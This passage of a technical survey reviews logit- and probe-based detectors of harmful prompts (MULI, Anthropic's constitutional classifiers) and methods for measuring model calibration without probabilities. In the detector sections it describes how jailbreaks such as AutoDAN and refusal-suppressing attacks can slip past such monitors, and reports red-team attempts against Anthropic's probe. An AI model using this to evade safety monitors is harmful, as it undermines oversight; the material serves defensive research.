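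The method relies on a side effect of refusal training. Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests, and refusals tend to open with the same few words, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" or "I". Models sometimes comply with a harmful request anyway, but these words still tend to have higher logits than they would after a harmless request. In the paper's example, a user asks for a role-play, and the most likely first word is "Of" (as in "Of course!"), with a probability of 0.8. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.03, so someone who receives only the text would see it about three times in a hundred runs.

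### Counting refusals or reading one logit

Hu and colleagues first estimated the probability of refusal by sampling. They had Llama 2 answer each prompt 100 times and counted the replies that began with a stock refusal phrase:

$$\text{PoR}(x) = \frac{\text{number of refusals in 100 replies to } x}{100}$$

This method needs only the model's text output. They then tried using the logit of a single refusal word at the first position of the response, which the model computes anyway. They tested both methods on the same 200 ToxicChat prompts, half of them labeled toxic, the data set's term for harmful. The last three columns of the table below give the true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, at three false-positive rates (FPR).

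| Score | Accuracy | AUPRC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 1 reply | 78.0% | 0.714 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals in 10 replies | 81.0% | 0.771 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals in 100 replies | 80.5% | 0.793 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 0.765 | 30% | 9% | 5% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 0.793 | 45% | 13% | 10% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 0.838 | 47% | 31% | 24% |

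Text-only access does not reduce accuracy here, and even a single reply is about as accurate as a logit. But text-only access does worse than logits when false positives must be rare. A hundred replies detect half of the toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 10% and none at 1%.

The cause is ties at the top of the ranking, as with repeated verdicts from GPT-4. Llama 2 refuses some harmless prompts almost every time, so they can score 100 out of 100 alongside toxic ones, and no threshold can separate them. More replies would break some of the ties, but sampling a hundred replies to each of the 5,083 prompts in ToxicChat's full test set would already mean generating about half a million. An evaluator could limit each reply to a few words, since only the opening matters, but would still need all the runs.

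The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. With 100 harmless prompts, an FPR of 0.1% allows no false alarms, so the 24% for "I" means that 24 toxic prompts scored above every harmless one. One more harmless prompt with a high score could have lowered that figure considerably. The logit of "Sorry" also correlates only weakly with the probability of refusal, so the two scores measure somewhat different things, and sampling noise can't account for the whole gap.

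### A regression over the whole vocabulary

The full MULI detector uses every token in the vocabulary. It converts each token's probability $p_i$ to log-odds, rescales the result to a standard mean and spread, and takes a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x), \qquad f_i(x) = \text{Norm}\!\left(\ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ from prompts with known labels $y$ (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) by minimising

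$$\sum_{(x,y)} \text{BCE}\bigl(\sigma(s(x)),\, y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises values far from the label. The second term, the lasso penalty, pushes the weights of uninformative tokens towards zero. A penalty like this is sensible because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while ToxicChat's training set has only 5,082 prompts, 384 of them toxic.

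In the trained detector, the weights for "Unable" and "Cannot" are among the top 1% of those that point towards toxicity, but the weight for "Sorry" is near zero. When trained on just ten prompts, one of them toxic, the detector reached an AUPRC of 0.769 on ToxicChat, above both Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation API.

### Results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%

When harmful messages are rare, even a modest false positive rate (FPR) produces far more false alarms than correct ones, as with Llama Guard and GPT-4. If 1,000 of a million messages are harmful, an FPR of 0.1% produces 999 false alarms, about one for every harmful message. Hu and colleagues therefore consider the true positive rate at a fixed low FPR probably the most relevant metric in practice.

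The researchers tested the detector on ToxicChat (362 toxic prompts and 4,721 harmless ones) and on a sample they labelled themselves (1,798 toxic and 5,221 harmless) from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. For each data set, they trained the detector on a separate portion of the same data.

| Detector | ToxicChat: AUPRC | ToxicChat: TPR at 1% FPR | ToxicChat: TPR at 0.1% FPR | LMSYS: AUPRC | LMSYS: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
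|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | 0.913 | 81.22% | 42.54% | 0.982 | 66.85% |
| Llama Guard | 0.701 | 49.72% | 5.25% | 0.927 | 7.29% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.631 | 38.95% | 6.08% | 0.976 | 63.74% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 0.540 | 33.98% | 8.29% | 0.836 | 2.00% |

At an FPR of 0.1% on the million messages, MULI would catch about 425 of the 1,000 harmful ones and Llama Guard about 53, each with 999 false alarms. Precision would be 30% for MULI and 5% for Llama Guard. Accuracy shows little of this difference. On ToxicChat, it was 97.7% for MULI and 95.5% for Llama Guard, and it would have been 92.9% for a filter that never flagged anything.

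GPT-4o returned only labels, because its prompt allowed just "Toxic" or "Not Toxic" as answers. It caught 71.8% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1.4%. When the researchers adjusted MULI's threshold to give the same false positive rate, it caught 86.7%. Meta's appendix lacked this kind of matched comparison.

MULI had an advantage in the table because it trained on each data set's own style of prompt and labelling. Training on LMSYS and testing on ToxicChat reduced its TPR at 0.1% FPR from 42.54% to 33.43%, still far above the other tools. When trained on ToxicChat and tested on LMSYS, it caught 31.31% of the toxic prompts, about half as many as OpenAI's tool. The claim that MULI beats existing detectors clearly holds on ToxicChat, but on LMSYS it only roughly matched OpenAI's tool, even when trained on LMSYS data.

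The low-FPR figures also depend on very few prompts. On ToxicChat, a 0.1% false positive rate allows four false alarms, so the highest-scoring prompts labelled harmless determine the threshold. The top three include "Tell me something risque" and a request for "naughty lines", which other annotators might well have labelled toxic. Changing a few labels could noticeably change the 42.54% detection rate.

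*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) gives a lower AUPRC of 0.829 for MULI on ToxicChat. This isn't an independent test, because its table credits the number to the 2023 paper that introduced ToxicChat, and that paper predates MULI.

### Would a short list of top tokens be enough?

Hu and colleagues did not test their detector on a short list of tokens, but they did test it with logprobs and with plain probabilities in place of log-odds. The TPR stayed at 42.54% with logprobs, so an API that returned the logprob of every token would be sufficient. When they used plain probabilities, the AUPRC fell to 0.365, and the detector caught only one of 362 toxic prompts at an FPR of 0.1%.

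Probabilities and logprobs carry the same information, but they affect a weighted sum very differently. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its logprob goes up by 6.9, while the probability hardly changes. Much of the useful signal therefore seems to lie in tokens that the model would almost never choose, which a list of the top 20 leaves out. Another possible explanation is that the training settings suited probabilities badly, but the trained weights also suggest that the signal is spread across many tokens. Hu and colleagues describe roughly the middle 70% of the weights as usually close to zero, which could leave around 10,000 tokens with some influence.

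As published, MULI needs the fourth level of access, the full vector, and can't run on commercial APIs that return 5, 8 or 20 logprobs. A reduced version might work, because "I" should be among the returned tokens whenever a refusal is likely, and it was the best single token in the small test. "Cannot" would probably be missing more often, because it usually comes second in a refusal, after "I".

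*SelfGrader* (2026) avoids the problem by prompting a guard model to grade the user's request with a single number, then reading the first-position logits of a few designated number tokens. A model that follows the instruction should put nearly all its probability on those tokens, so a short list would probably contain the important ones. The method requires a separate model call for every request, which MULI was designed to avoid.

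A detector that uses only the probability of the most likely first token can fail badly. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this as its simplest way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The method assumes that models answer jailbreaks less confidently than ordinary prompts. Against an automated attack called AutoDAN, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on Llama 2 7B but 0.05 on Vicuna 13B. A value that far below 0.5 means that Vicuna answered the jailbreaks more confidently than the harmless prompts. Reversing the rule would fix that case but not hand-written jailbreaks, where the AUROC for Vicuna 13B was 0.55, close to chance.

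Chen and colleagues raised the AutoDAN figure for Vicuna 13B to 0.94 by adding an encouraging instruction before the prompt and raising the softmax temperature. The effect of the temperature change can't be computed from the top probability alone. In their example, one prompt has logits of 10, 9 and 1, and another has 10, 8 and 8. At temperature 1, the top probabilities are 0.731 and 0.787, which suggests more confidence on the second prompt. At temperature 2, they are 0.619 and 0.576, which reverses the order.

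A company that builds on a text-only API can still use MULI by running it on an open-weight model such as Llama 2 and sending only low-scoring requests to the API. The company then has to run a second model, which MULI otherwise avoids. This workaround is less useful to a safety evaluator because it measures how close the open-weight model came to refusing a request, which may be quite different from how close the tested model came.

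### Dependence on refusal training

Hu and colleagues built MULI detectors on 15 models or versions of models and found that those with stronger resistance to jailbreaks generally gave better detectors. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR on ToxicChat was 46% with Llama 2 13B and 29% with Llama 3 8B. Reducing the precision of Llama 2 7B's weights cut the TPR from 44% to 18%, so a detector tested on one version of a model may perform much worse on a lower-precision version.

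Refusal can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2, a 2019 model with no refusal training, still gave an AUPRC of 0.635, about the same as OpenAI's moderation API. A model's next-word predictions depend on the topic, and the regression can presumably learn which topics tend to be toxic.

Harmful requests that the model is willing to answer are more worrying. One of the toxic prompts that MULI scored lowest contains no alarming words. It asks for "Walter whites recipe", a reference to a television character who makes methamphetamine. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states for harmful requests resembled one another whether or not the model went on to refuse.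 At the last token of the whole prompt, where the model predicts its first response token, the hidden states grouped by refusal instead, and harmful requests that the model accepted resembled harmless ones.

MULI reads the logits at that second position. This is consistent with the 42.54%, because a request can be closer to the harmless group on average and still have a somewhat raised logit for "Cannot". But MULI's reliance on that position suggests that its signal is weakest for the requests that refusal training has already failed to stop. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact, which would make them hard for MULI to catch. Hu and colleagues included jailbreaks in their data but did not test attackers trying to evade the detector, or users who had fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals.

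### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic also wanted to avoid paying for a second model. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the system by about 25%. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested cheaper monitors to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

One kind of monitor was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's hidden activations that predicts whether a prompt is harmful. The best low-compute version gives each token $t$ a score $s_t$, keeps a running average $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, and uses the highest value of $m_t$ as the score for the whole prompt, so one dangerous sentence in a long document can still get the whole prompt flagged. A probe that averaged over the entire prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the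 test. The other kind of monitor reuses all the model's computations up to its last layer and retrains only a copy of that layer as a classifier.

The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that costs 25% as much to run as the main model. The running-average probe's performance was between that of classifiers costing 2% and 9% as much as the main model. Anthropic gives illustrative costs of about 4% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probe, but withholds the actual costs for commercial reasons. The metric was the area under the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. These results can't be compared directly with MULI's because the models, data and metric all differ.

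MULI and Anthropic's probes are closely related. In a typical language model, the logits are a linear function of the last hidden state, so a regression on raw logits amounts to a probe of the last layer at a single position. Anthropic's probes can also use other layers and every token of the prompt, including the position where Zhao and colleagues found a representation of harmfulness rather than refusal. If a customer were given the full logit vector, they could run MULI but not these probes, which require white-box access.

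Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had not tested their monitors against people trying to defeat them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 against such attackers. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, which it could not do with labels alone. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

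In a separate comparison, the researchers set every classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of about 0.1% on ordinary conversations, the level Hu and colleagues emphasised. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

Other recent work also favours hidden states over output logits. Jiao, Liu and colleagues report in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) that a detector using many internal layers substantially outperformed open guard models, which they criticise for relying on the last layer alone. But hidden-state detectors still depend on the model's training. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025), one such detector scored 69.2 on ToxicChat with an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model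 and only 48.3 with the base version.

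## Calibration: GPT-4's published curve and estimates made without probabilities

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant, in GPT-4's case partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are correct, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. Outsiders have never been able to check the 0.007 figure, and researchers have since looked for ways to measure calibration without access to probabilities.

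### What OpenAI plotted

OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each question, it took the model's probability for each of the answers A, B, C and D, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted the share of correct answers in each bin. For the pre-trained model, the points lay close to the diagonal, where the model's probability equals the share of correct answers. After post-training, the points were well away from the diagonal.

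The plot counts all four options, so its ECE is lower than one that counts only the model's chosen answer. If a model always gives its top option a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.033, and the top option is right 70% of the time, the ECE for the top options alone is 0.20. When all four options are counted, the top options are a quarter of the data and contribute 0.05. The other options are each right 10% of the time, which contributes another 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10. If GPT-4's errors followed the same pattern, its ECE of 0.074 would be about 0.15 on the scale that most later papers use.

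Repeating the first plot requires the pre-trained model, which OpenAI did not offer through its public API. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) noted in *HELM Lite*, a Stanford University benchmark, that they had no access to the base models behind GPT-4 and Claude. The second plot requires answer probabilities, which the API did not return for GPT-4 until December 2023. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) had already included a calibration plot that March, based on questions for the US medical licensing exam. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct, compared with 55% of the answers that GPT-3.5 rated about as highly.

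Researchers can at least study how post-training affects calibration in models with public weights. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were reasonably well calibrated. The third version was significantly miscalibrated. It had also been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The paper attributes the difference to DPO's loss, which is not "proper". A proper loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, and the other two training methods use one.

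Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated, which casts doubt on the suggestion in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* that calibration improves with scale. The paper compared only two models, which also differed in their training.

The damage to calibration is reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored the calibration of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the model on correct answers. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without fixing the underlying problem. The direction of OpenAI's result is therefore credible, but evidence from other models can't confirm its size.

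### Deferring to a human and trusting a risk score

Calibration matters for safety when someone acts on a probability directly. Suppose a hospital's system shows a patient any answer with a probability above 0.95 and refers the rest to a doctor. On the exam questions above, GPT-3.5's answers in that range would have been wrong nearly half the time. A risk score has the same weakness. If missing a harmful message costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, an operator should flag a message when its probability of harm $p$ satisfies

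$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. This rule works only if one in a hundred messages that score 0.01 is harmful. An operator with plenty of labelled traffic can choose the threshold by testing different values on that traffic, which only requires the scores to rank messages well. Calibration matters more when labels are scarce or when the relative severity of the two errors differs between users.

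*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) tested deferral with recalibrated scores. GPT-4o's raw confidence was exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini's on 45.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark. Rejecting every question with a calibrated confidence below $1-q$ kept the error rate on the remaining questions to roughly $q$ or less, so an operator willing to accept a 5% error rate would reject questions below 0.95.

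Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) made calibration one of its standard metrics in 2022. It computed ECE from the model's answer probabilities, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Its successor, HELM Lite, dropped the metric in December 2023. Liang and colleagues said they did this because many newer models did not expose probabilities through their APIs. They also dropped perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text, partly for the same reason. The results therefore omitted calibration even for the ten tested models with public weights, for which it was easy to measure. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since 1 June 2026.

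Developers have stopped reporting calibration themselves, and missing access can't be the reason, because every developer can read its own model's probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures, even though six of the nine models have public weights. They blame convention and propose adding a calibration column to every leaderboard. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, but the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

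Reporting ECE alone could mislead, though. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained only to minimise ECE reached an ECE close to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options. The Brier score would reveal this problem because it also penalises uninformative predictions.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest substitute for token probabilities is verbalised confidence. The evaluator asks the model to add a probability to its answer, such as "85%", and calculates ECE or the Brier score from these probabilities. This works through any text-only API, and also for long answers, where no single token represents the claim. For models trained to follow instructions, the stated probability is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities, according to work by Tian and colleagues (2023) and others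 that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite.

But a stated number is generated text that reports the model's confidence, and it need not match the probability of the answer token. A model might give "unsafe" a token probability of 0.99 and then write "80% sure", perhaps because people often write such phrases. Either signal can be well calibrated when the other is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that the stated number depends on the wording of the prompt, and that it doesn't separate whether the model has information about its own uncertainty from whether it expresses that information accurately.

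Stated confidence is the right thing to measure when studying how users will react, because users see only the text. It is a poor substitute for token probabilities when a filter or a deferral rule will use those probabilities.

The errors in stated confidence differ in direction, so an evaluator can't correct them with one standard adjustment. In *are language models good at making predictions*, a blog post about forecasting questions, GPT-4 was overconfident at both ends of the scale. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened only about 60–75% of the time. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, found that OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems. It was right 96.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 84%. On the same problems, o4-mini was right 96.9% of the time,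 with an average confidence of 99%.

*I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) compared stated and token confidence on a deferral task. The models translated questions into SQL, a language for querying databases, and could ask a person for a hint. Receiving a hint for every question raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 31% to 51%, but each hint took up someone's time, so the aim was for models to ask only when they needed to. In the main version, a model saw its own query and the result of running it, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether it needed help. Its score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

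The researchers lowered the threshold on this score to plot the gain in accuracy against the share of questions with requests for help. They normalised the area under that curve so that random requests give 0.5. They then repeated the test with a stated probability in place of the token score.

Six of the seven models that provided token probabilities did better with them than with stated probabilities. Switching to stated probabilities lowered GPT-4 Turbo's area from 0.664 to 0.485, slightly worse than asking at random, and GPT-4o's from 0.599 to 0.515. Mixtral's area hardly changed, and Llama 3 did slightly better with stated probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo, the switch lowered the area more than hiding the result of running the query, which lowered it only to 0.581. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which didn't provide token probabilities, reached 0.562 and 0.617 with stated ones, so stated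 probabilities are still of some use.

This metric, like average precision, depends only on the order of the scores. GPT-4 Turbo's stated probabilities did not rank the questions usefully, and no order-preserving rescaling could have fixed that. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at stating their confidence.

### Counting repeated answers

The other common substitute is sampling frequency, the share of repeated runs that give a particular answer. Unlike stated confidence, it estimates the token probability itself, if the API doesn't truncate the distribution and the answer is a single word.

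The estimates are noisy, and the noise makes a model look less calibrated than it is. Imagine a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question, and "yes" is correct 70% of the time. Its true calibration error is zero. With one run per question, every estimate is either 1 or 0. Among the questions at 1, "yes" is correct 70% of the time, a gap of 0.3. Among those at 0, "yes" is also correct 70% of the time, a gap of 0.7. The ECE comes out as

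$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

With eight runs per question and a bin for each possible count, it would be 0.13, and with a hundred runs it would still be about 0.04. Adding questions doesn't help, because the distortion comes from the error in each question's estimate. Sampling works better for a model whose probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, since one run then usually gives nearly the right value.

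### One threshold query per question

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure calibration with one call per question and no returned probabilities. The method requires an API that accepts logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to one token's logit.

The model must answer with one of two tokens, say A for true and B for false. Let $z_+$ and $z_-$ be their logits. The hidden score is the probability of "true" when only these two tokens count:

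$$S = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

The score $S$ is at least $t$ exactly when $z_+ - z_-$ is at least $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, the log-odds of $t$. So the evaluator adds $-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ to the logit of "true" and sets the temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the token with the higher logit. The model then answers "true" exactly when $S$ is at least $t$.

For example, a hidden score of 0.8 means that the logit of "true" exceeds the logit of "false" by 1.386. To test whether the score reaches 0.9, the evaluator adds a bias of −2.197 to the logit of "true". The difference becomes −0.811, so the model answers "false" and the evaluator learns that the score is below 0.9. With a threshold of 0.7, the bias is −0.847 and the answer stays "true".

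An evaluator could find the score by binary search, repeating the query with different thresholds. Plaud and colleagues credit this approach to earlier work on extracting logits. They wanted to know what an evaluator can learn from one query per question, which is no more queries than an ordinary test run needs.

To estimate calibration error, we divide the scores $S$ into $M$ bins of equal width, with boundaries $t_0 = 0, t_1, \ldots, t_M = 1$. Let $Y$ be 1 if "true" is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $Q_t$ be 1 if the score is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise. When the scores are visible, bin $m$ contributes the sum of $Y - S$ over the questions in that bin, divided by the total number of questions. One-bit access hides both the value of $S$ and which bin a question belongs to.

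Plaud and colleagues replace $S$ by the bin's midpoint, $a_m$. To identify the questions in a bin, they use the fact that $Q_{t_{m-1}} - Q_{t_m}$ is 1 for a score inside bin $m$ and 0 elsewhere. Computing that difference for one question would take two queries, so they split the questions at random into $M$ groups and query each group at a single threshold. Group $I_m$, with $n_m$ questions, gets threshold $t_m$. The estimated contribution of bin $m$ is then a difference between the averages of two groups:

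$$\hat\Delta_m = \frac{1}{n_{m-1}}\sum_{i \in I_{m-1}} (Y_i - a_m)\,Q_{t_{m-1}}(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in I_m} (Y_i - a_m)\,Q_{t_m}(i)$$

The estimate of the calibration error is $\sum_m |\hat\Delta_m|$. Thresholds 0 and 1 need no queries because their answers are known in advance.

To see the effect of using midpoints, suppose every group had the same mixture of scores as the ten messages from the background section. With two bins, the upper bin contributes 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.075 and the lower bin contributes 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.025. The estimate is 0.10, compared with 0.132 from the actual scores, and the lower bin's contribution has the wrong sign. With five bins, the estimate is 0.22, compared with 0.208 from the actual scores.

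More bins make the midpoints more accurate but leave fewer questions at each threshold. With $N$ questions in total, each group has about $N/M$, so the noise in each bin is of order $\sqrt{M/N}$. The absolute values stop this noise from cancelling, and over $M$ bins it adds up to $M\sqrt{M/N}$. Using midpoints and averaging within bins adds an error of order $1/M$. Squaring both gives the bound

$$\text{mean squared error} \le C\left(\frac{M^3}{N} + \frac{1}{M^2}\right)$$

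where $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes that the true frequency changes smoothly with the score. The bound is lowest when $M$ grows like $N^{1/5}$, which makes the squared error of order $N^{-2/5}$. With visible probabilities, the first term is only $M/N$, the best $M$ grows like $N^{1/3}$, and the squared error is of order $N^{-2/3}$.

If both bounds describe the real errors, halving the typical error takes 8 times as many questions with visible probabilities and 32 times as many with one-bit queries. In simulations with a perfectly calibrated classifier, the one-bit estimator's squared error fell roughly as $N^{-0.41}$, close to the predicted exponent of −0.40. It fell faster when the classifier was miscalibrated. It is an open question whether another one-bit estimator could do better.

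**Estimating the Brier score.** This is easier, because a squared error can be written as an average over thresholds. If the correct answer is "true", the squared error is

$$(1-S)^2 = \int_S^1 2(1-t)\,dt$$

and if it is "false", the squared error is

$$S^2 = \int_0^S 2t\,dt$$

The evaluator draws a random threshold $U$ between 0 and 1 for each question and makes one query, with answer $B = 1$ if $S \ge U$ and $B = 0$ otherwise. The question's estimated squared error is

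$$\hat b = 2\left[\,Y(1-U)(1-B) + (1-Y)\,U B\,\right]$$

For example, a true statement with a hidden score of 0.72 has a squared error of 0.28² = 0.0784. In 72% of draws, the threshold $U$ is below the score and the estimate is 0. In the other 28%, the estimate is $2(1-U)$, which averages 0.28. The overall average is 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.0784, which equals the squared error, so the estimator is unbiased.

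A single estimate is very rough, but the noise averages out over many questions. For a true statement with score $s$, the random threshold adds a variance of

$$\frac{4}{3}(1-s)^3 - (1-s)^4$$

This is largest at $s = 0$, where it equals 1/3, and the same limit holds for false statements. One-bit access therefore adds at most $1/(3N)$ to the variance of the average. With 1,000 questions, the added standard deviation is at most 0.018.

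The logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, has no such limit. For a true statement with a score of 0.001, uniform thresholds add a variance of about 950. Plaud and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing thresholds near 0 and 1 more often and correcting for the uneven choice. With Qwen 2.5 on the yes/no test BoolQ, this cut the typical error from about 1.15 to 0.26, which is still large. The Brier score is probably the better choice for someone who needs a single measure under one-bit access.

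### Tests on four open-weight models

Plaud and colleagues tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used 3,270 questions from BoolQ and 56,168 true-or-false statements, made by turning each four-option MMLU question into four statements. Because the models' weights are public, they could compute the ECE from the actual probabilities and compare every estimate with it.

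The last five columns below give each method's typical error (root mean squared error) relative to that reference. "Extraction" means finding the hidden logit difference by binary search.

| Model and test | ECE from probabilities | One-bit, 1 query | Verbalised, 1 query | Sampling, 1 query | Sampling, 8 queries | Extraction, 4 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
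| Llama, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Qwen, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.002 | <0.001 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

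At one query per question, the one-bit method had the lowest error in six of the eight cases. Both exceptions involve Qwen. Its probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1, and in that range a single sample is nearly as good as the score.

In the row for Llama on MMLU, both of the usual substitutes greatly overestimated the ECE. It was only 0.060 and an estimate can't be negative, so the errors of 0.371 for sampling and 0.404 for verbalised confidence must be overestimates. An evaluator using either would have judged a fairly well-calibrated model to be badly miscalibrated. The figures for verbalised confidence measure how far its ECE was from that of the token probabilities, so a large difference can mean that the stated numbers were better calibrated, as may have been the case for Qwen on BoolQ.

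On average, extraction needed about four to five queries per question to match the one-bit method. It improved quickly with more queries, and with eight its error was 0.002 or less in every case. For BoolQ, eight queries per question means about 26,000 one-token calls, which are usually easier to get than labelled questions. An evaluator with a few hundred carefully labelled safety questions would do better to extract the scores, while one-bit queries suit large test sets and tight call limits.

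Plaud and colleagues also found that the choice of answer letter affects the score. When they swapped A and B but kept the statement the same, the probability of "true" moved by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Llama, but only 6 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. They therefore assigned the letters at random for each question. Any such test partly measures the effect of the prompt format, even with access to the probabilities.

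### Recalibration by temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to repair miscalibrated scores. It multiplies the log-odds of every score by the same number $\alpha$, which is equivalent to dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/\alpha$:

$$q_\alpha(S) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \ln\frac{S}{1-S}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The evaluator chooses the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled questions. For an overconfident model, $\alpha$ is below 1 and moves every score towards 0.5 without changing the order of the scores.

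Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't correct every calibration error. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a Llama model trained with DPO from 0.195 to 0.113, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 0.024. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, so a customer with only probabilities has to use methods like temperature scaling. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) recalibrated GPT-4o without labelled answers, with the small pre-trained model Gemma 3 12B as a reference, and lowered its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

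Plaud and colleagues fit the temperature with one-bit queries. Their method works because temperature scaling preserves order, so $S \ge t$ exactly when $q_\alpha(S) \ge q_\alpha(t)$. An evaluator who learns whether the original score reaches $t$ therefore also knows whether the rescaled score reaches $q_\alpha(t)$ for every $\alpha$, and can compare thousands of temperatures without querying the model again.

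Their first version of the loss was unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$ but failed in practice. In any finite sample, it shrank to zero as $\alpha$ approached zero, so the search could prefer a temperature that made every score nearly 0.5. The true loss of such scores is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. They fixed this by measuring each loss relative to a constant prediction of 0.5:

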